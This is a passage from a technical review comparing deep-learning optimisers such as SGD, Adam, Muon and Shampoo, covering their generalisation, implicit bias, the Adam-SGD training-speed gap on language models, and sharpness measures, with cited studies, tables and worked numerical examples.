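In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019), Choi, Shallue and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with the original code. They reproduced the gap when they tuned only the initial learning rate. When they also tuned momentum and ε, SGD, momentum, RMSprop and Adam reached nearly the same test error. They argue that a fully tuned Adam should never do worse than SGD with momentum, because a very large ε makes P almost constant, which turns Adam into SGD with momentum.

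This argument supports Adam as an algorithm but not the rescaling. Choi and colleagues' best ImageNet result, 77.1% accuracy, came from a variant of Adam with ε = 9,475, which leaves almost no rescaling. A result from their own CIFAR-10 setup is more informative about the geometry. Tuning only the learning-rate schedule brought all the optimisers to the same test error, within the error bars.

The broad claim that adaptive methods generalise worse is therefore out of date. Researchers still find that SGD does better in some cases, depending on the architecture, batch size and kind of test data.

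### Similar training loss, different features

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rich and the Simple* that Adam can learn more complex features than SGD. Their theory uses two-dimensional data with one class in a cluster on the left and the other in two clusters on the right, one above the other. The best boundary between the classes is bent. They analyse a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights, trained on unlimited data with a linear loss.

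Gradient flow turns every hidden unit towards the horizontal axis, so the network learns a straight boundary. With sign descent, even a small vertical gradient moves a unit as far as a large horizontal one. Many units therefore end up pointing diagonally, and the boundary bends. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that such a boundary has lower test error under certain conditions on the clusters. In an experiment with 5,000 samples, Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher at a comparable training loss.

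The differences were much larger when the training data contained a simple feature that was misleading at test time. In one task, the network had to tell images of the digit 0 from images of 1 and 2. In training, the 0s had a red patch and the other digits had a green one, and the colours were switched in the test images. In the Dominoes task, the bottom half of each image showed a car or truck, which always determined the label, and the top half showed a digit, which agreed with the label 95% of the time. A third task used artificial Boolean features.

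| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with switched colours, accuracy | 66.6% | 86% |
| Dominoes, accuracy on the worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Dominoes, worst group after refitting the last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Boolean features, accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |

The Boolean comparison is the most informative about implicit bias, because Vasudeva and colleagues compared the optimisers at the lowest comparable training loss that both reached. Refitting the Dominoes networks showed that those trained with SGD had also learned something about the vehicles, but their last layers had hardly used it.

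A preference for simple features is harmful only if the simple feature is misleading. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) demonstrates this by adding a misleading pixel to images of digits and comparing SGD, Adam and Muon, an optimiser that makes the singular values of each matrix update nearly equal. SGD could outperform both Adam and Muon when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature. As the pixel became brighter, Muon overtook SGD.

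The choice of axes also matters. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) concludes that Adam's preference for richer solutions depends on the geometry of the data and is not intrinsic to the algorithm. This is consistent with the mechanism in the three-cluster example, where the horizontal and vertical axes determine which directions sign descent treats equally.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, measured forgetting instead of accuracy on a single task. They trained a small network on three versions of a digit dataset in sequence, each with its pixels in a different order. They tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo separately and averaged the results over ten random starts. Shampoo forgot the least, and its hidden representations occupied fewer dimensions. They attribute this to the off-diagonal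 entries of Shampoo's preconditioner, which Adam lacks. However, they describe their examples as closer to thought experiments, and the comparison with AdamW doesn't isolate the effect of those entries.

They also propose choosing a preconditioner based on the solution it leads to, even if it slows training. For example, multiplying each parameter's gradient by |θᵢ|^β slows down small parameters and so favours sparse solutions. When training starts very close to zero and takes very small steps to fit 2a + b = 5, using β = ½ leads to (a, b) = (2.22, 0.56), whereas gradient descent leads to (2, 1). The end point is easy to calculate because this preconditioner, unlike Adam's P, depends only on the current parameters.

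Lower training loss does not necessarily mean better features. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) found that a quasi-Newton method, which estimates curvature from past gradients, could reach deeper minima than SGD, but that these minima generalised less well. In *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026), Adam reached nearly 50% lower loss than SGD at one learning rate, yet the features were about equally useful for classification. The test was small, and its unusual objective could fall without any change in feature quality.

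### Why Adam trains language models faster

On language models, Adam and SGD differ mainly in training speed. Choi and colleagues found that Adam needed 60% as many steps as SGD with momentum to reach a target error on a transformer. *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (2023) removed gradient noise by training with full batches, and the gap between Adam and SGD stayed the same or grew. This was evidence against a leading explanation, which attributed the gap to gradient noise, partly because of reports that the noise was heavy-tailed. Sign descent, which did poorly with small batches, closed most of the gap in full-batch training.

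This result limits how much the solvable models can explain. In those models, RMSprop's advantage came from noise that was stronger in steep directions. Adam must also benefit from something that is present even without noise, such as the size of the gradients or the oscillation that the central flow describes.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, attribute Adam's advantage to word frequencies. A few words are very common and most are rare, and gradient descent reduces the loss on rare words slowly. They reproduce the effect with image networks and linear models by making some classes much rarer than others. They also prove, for a linear model in continuous time, that gradient descent is slow on rare classes and sign descent is not.

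A simplified model shows the size of the effect. Suppose each word has its own parameter u, starting at 0, and adds πe^(−u) to the loss, where π is the word's frequency. Gradient flow moves u at speed πe^(−u), so cutting the word's own loss, e^(−u), to a tenth takes time 9/π. This time is 90 for a word that makes up 10% of the text and 90,000 for one that makes up 0.01%. Sign flow moves every u at speed 1, so it takes 2.3 for both words.

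Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, looked for settings in which SGD works. When they trained a 160-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens, SGD with well-tuned momentum matched Adam at a batch size of 64 but did much worse at 1,024. In longer runs, SGD did slightly better than Adam on a 410-million-parameter model at a batch size of 8 and on a one-billion-parameter model at a batch size of 16.

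Rare words are just as rare in small batches, so Srećković and colleagues conclude that class imbalance alone does not cause the gap. The two findings conflict less than this suggests. For the same number of tokens, a batch size of 64 allows 16 times as many steps as a batch size of 1,024. If curvature limits the learning rate, these extra steps give gradient descent more time to learn the slow directions, including those for rare words. Consistent with this, Srećković and colleagues found that the gap shrank when they trained for more steps at a fixed batch size, and that large-batch SGD was furthest behind on rare words.

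They also tested whether Adam's advantage comes from the direction or the length of its steps. At a batch size of 1,024, steps with Adam's direction and SGD's length performed about as well as Adam, while steps with SGD's direction and Adam's length performed like SGD. This is direct evidence that rescaling coordinates differently matters for training speed, since multiplying every coordinate by the same number can't change the direction.

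However, the small-batch results may understate how well Adam can perform. Srećković and colleagues kept β2 at 0.95, while Marek and colleagues' experiments indicate that small batches need a much higher value. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* that tuning β1 and β2 separately brought Adam's performance closer to SGD's at batch sizes near 1.

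Zhang and colleagues extended the comparison to images, graphs and genomes. In most of their setups, SGD reached the lower training loss with small batches and Adam with large ones, but the batch size at which they crossed over varied widely. Their results count against explaining the gap by uneven token frequencies alone or by attention alone. On human DNA, which has a vocabulary of only five symbols in nearly equal proportions, SGD's loss was still about 11% higher than Adam's. Replacing attention with convolutions in a language model did not remove the gap.

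They also reversed the ranking by changing the architecture. They started from ResNet-50 and added features of ConvNeXt, a newer image network, one at a time. The table gives the training loss after one pass through ImageNet-21K at a batch size of 1,024.

| Architecture | Adam | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.13 | 5.34 |
| With layer normalisation | 7.73 | 7.16 |
| With GeLU activations as well | 6.28 | 6.31 |
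| With depthwise convolutions as well | 6.07 | 6.79 |
| ConvNeXt | 5.96 | 6.88 |

The lowest loss in the table is SGD's on the original ResNet-50, so an architecture that favours Adam isn't necessarily a better one.

In a language model with 50 million parameters, using Adam only for the output layer and SGD for the rest closed 69% of the gap between SGD and Adam. This agrees with the class-imbalance explanation, because each word has its own weights in the output layer. Also using Adam for the embedding and normalisation layers closed 88% of the gap.

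To explain the crossover, Zhang and colleagues compare convergence bounds for normalised SGD and SignSGD, both with momentum. The comparison depends on r, the ratio of the loss's smoothness constant in the largest-coordinate length to its smoothness constant in ordinary length. With d parameters, the bounds favour SignSGD at large enough batch sizes if r is below d^(1/3), and normalised SGD at every batch size if r is above it. For the Hessian diag(100, 1), r is 1.01 and the threshold is 1.26. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees raises r to 2, which again removes the advantage of coordinate-wise steps. These are upper bounds, and each bounds the gradient in a norm suited to its algorithm, so they can suggest a pattern but do not establish which algorithm is faster.

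Other experiments concern Adam's moving averages. In *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025), Orvieto and Gower prove that Adam's step can take the form given earlier, ηm/√(m² + s), only if β1 = β2. According to *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026), they also found that equal values preserve much of Adam's performance on language models. If so, Adam doesn't need the much longer memory of v that produced anti-regularisation in the finite-step analysis. *How to Set β1, β2 in Adam* (2025) derives a slightly different rule, β1 = √β2, but its proof that this rule is optimal assumes that the gradients don't depend on the optimiser's earlier steps, although in training they do.

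### Training speed and generalisation in a single pass

Large language models usually see most of their training text only once, so the loss on each new batch, measured before the update, estimates the loss on unseen text. An optimiser that lowers the training loss faster therefore also lowers the test loss faster, whether or not it is biased towards solutions that generalise better.

The gap between the optimisers also depends on whether training makes one pass over the data or many. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model for 80 epochs on 10 million tokens, and both optimisers brought the training loss close to zero, though SGD took longer. In a single pass over a billion tokens, SGD's loss remained higher. Theories about which zero-loss solution an optimiser selects apply only to the first experiment.

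Researchers can look for a difference in implicit bias after a single pass by comparing how models with similar validation loss perform on other tasks. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) comes close to this comparison, training 130-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens with either AdamW alone or Muon for some of the weights. Their validation losses differed by 0.017. Muon scored higher on four of seven tasks and AdamW on three, and the average accuracies differed by 0.3 points. Models this small perform near chance on several of the tasks, so the comparison could have missed a real difference.

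*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that validation loss predicted performance on other tasks regardless of model size or how the training data was extended, but it did not compare optimisers. This relationship may not hold across optimisers, because *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that models that differed only in weight decay sometimes had similar pretraining loss but different accuracy after fine-tuning.

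*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports that Muon's features cope better with corrupted inputs and adapt better to new tasks than those of Adam or SGD. Every optimiser had the same training budget and a separately tuned learning rate. This is a fair way to choose an optimiser, but the networks may have reached different losses, so some of Muon's advantage could come from faster training.

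### Sharpness as a predictor

Much of the theory connects optimisers to generalisation through sharpness, assuming that flatter minima perform better on new data. The earlier example L = ½(3/2 − 2θ₁θ₂)² shows a problem with this assumption. If a network's output depends only on the product θ₁θ₂, every setting with a product of ¾ makes the same predictions and has the same test error, even though some of these minima are sharper than others.

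| θ₁, θ₂ | Largest eigenvalue of H | tr(Diag(H)^½) | Σ θᵢ²Hᵢᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87, 0.87 (flattest) | 6.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.58, 1.28 (end of the sign flow) | 8.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| 0.35, 2.13 (end of gradient flow) | 18.6 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.0075, 100 | 40,000 | 200 | 4.5 |

Sign flow reached a much flatter minimum than gradient flow, but in such a network this makes no difference to test error. Any later drift along these minima doesn't affect it either. Adam's measure of sharpness, in the third column, can also change without affecting test error. The last column measures how much the loss curves when each parameter moves by a fraction of its own size, and rescaling leaves it unchanged.

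*Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) recounts a 2017 result by Dinh and colleagues that rescaling a network that generalises well can make it arbitrarily sharp. It also cites a large 2020 study by Jiang and colleagues, in which sharpness-based measures had the highest correlation with generalisation among those tested. The two results are compatible, since ordinary training may rarely produce such extreme rescalings. But rescaling is more likely to distort comparisons between optimisers, because Adam and SGD scale the parameters differently.

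The correlation also depends on the test data. Vasudeva and colleagues cite 2023 work by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which flatness could correlate with better performance on data like the training set, but was uninformative or even harmful when the test data differed from it.

Several recent papers therefore measure sharpness in ways that take the parameterisation into account. *Monge SAM* (Jacobsen and Arvanitidis, 2025) replaces ordinary distance with one derived from the loss surface, and *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher matrix. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) measures how unevenly the Hessian's curvature is spread over directions. It reports that this measure correlates strongly with generalisation, and that training with a penalty on it outperformed existing methods that seek flat minima.

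Other adjustments use the size of the parameters. One measure in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) multiplies sharpness by an overall parameter magnitude. Such a single factor wouldn't help in the table, where the length of θ rises with the sharpness. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) bounds test error using both sharpness and parameter norm. It argues that rescaling often lowers one while raising the other, so the combination is more robust than sharpness alone.

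A measure should ignore irrelevant rescalings, but doing so does not ensure that it predicts test performance. In the diagonal linear network of Li and colleagues, tr(H) was 4Σ|wᵢ|, which favours the sparse solution that generalises best. The size-adjusted measure from the table would be 4Σwᵢ² there, and splitting a weight of 4 into two weights of 2 lowers it from 64 to 32. It would therefore favour the less sparse solution, which makes the unadjusted measure the better guide here.

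### Other differences between training runs

Even careful comparisons change more than the geometry, including the learning-rate schedule. Tuning that schedule was enough to remove the CIFAR-10 gap. The solvable models suggest that RMSprop may need a longer final phase at a low learning rate than SGD does.

Weight decay is hard to match because its effect depends on the optimiser. At the same decay setting, SGD with η = 0.1 shrinks the parameters 100 times faster per step than AdamW with η = 0.001. Zhang and colleagues left weight decay out of their main experiments and found consistent results when they repeated some of them with weight decay.

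Batch size can reverse the ranking of optimisers, even among methods more elaborate than Adam. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* tuned each optimiser separately at every batch size. At 128K, a variant of SOAP had a lower validation loss than Shampoo (3.254 against 3.265), but at 2M Shampoo's loss was lower (3.362 against 3.383).

The stopping point matters most when training continues after the network has fitted its data. The margin results imply that two researchers who stop at different times may then measure different biases of the same optimiser. Stopping at equal training loss compares the solutions more fairly, while stopping each optimiser at its best validation score shows what a practitioner would gain. The two rules can give different winners, as in Wilson and colleagues' parsing experiment, where Adam reached its best score early and then improved only on the training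 set.
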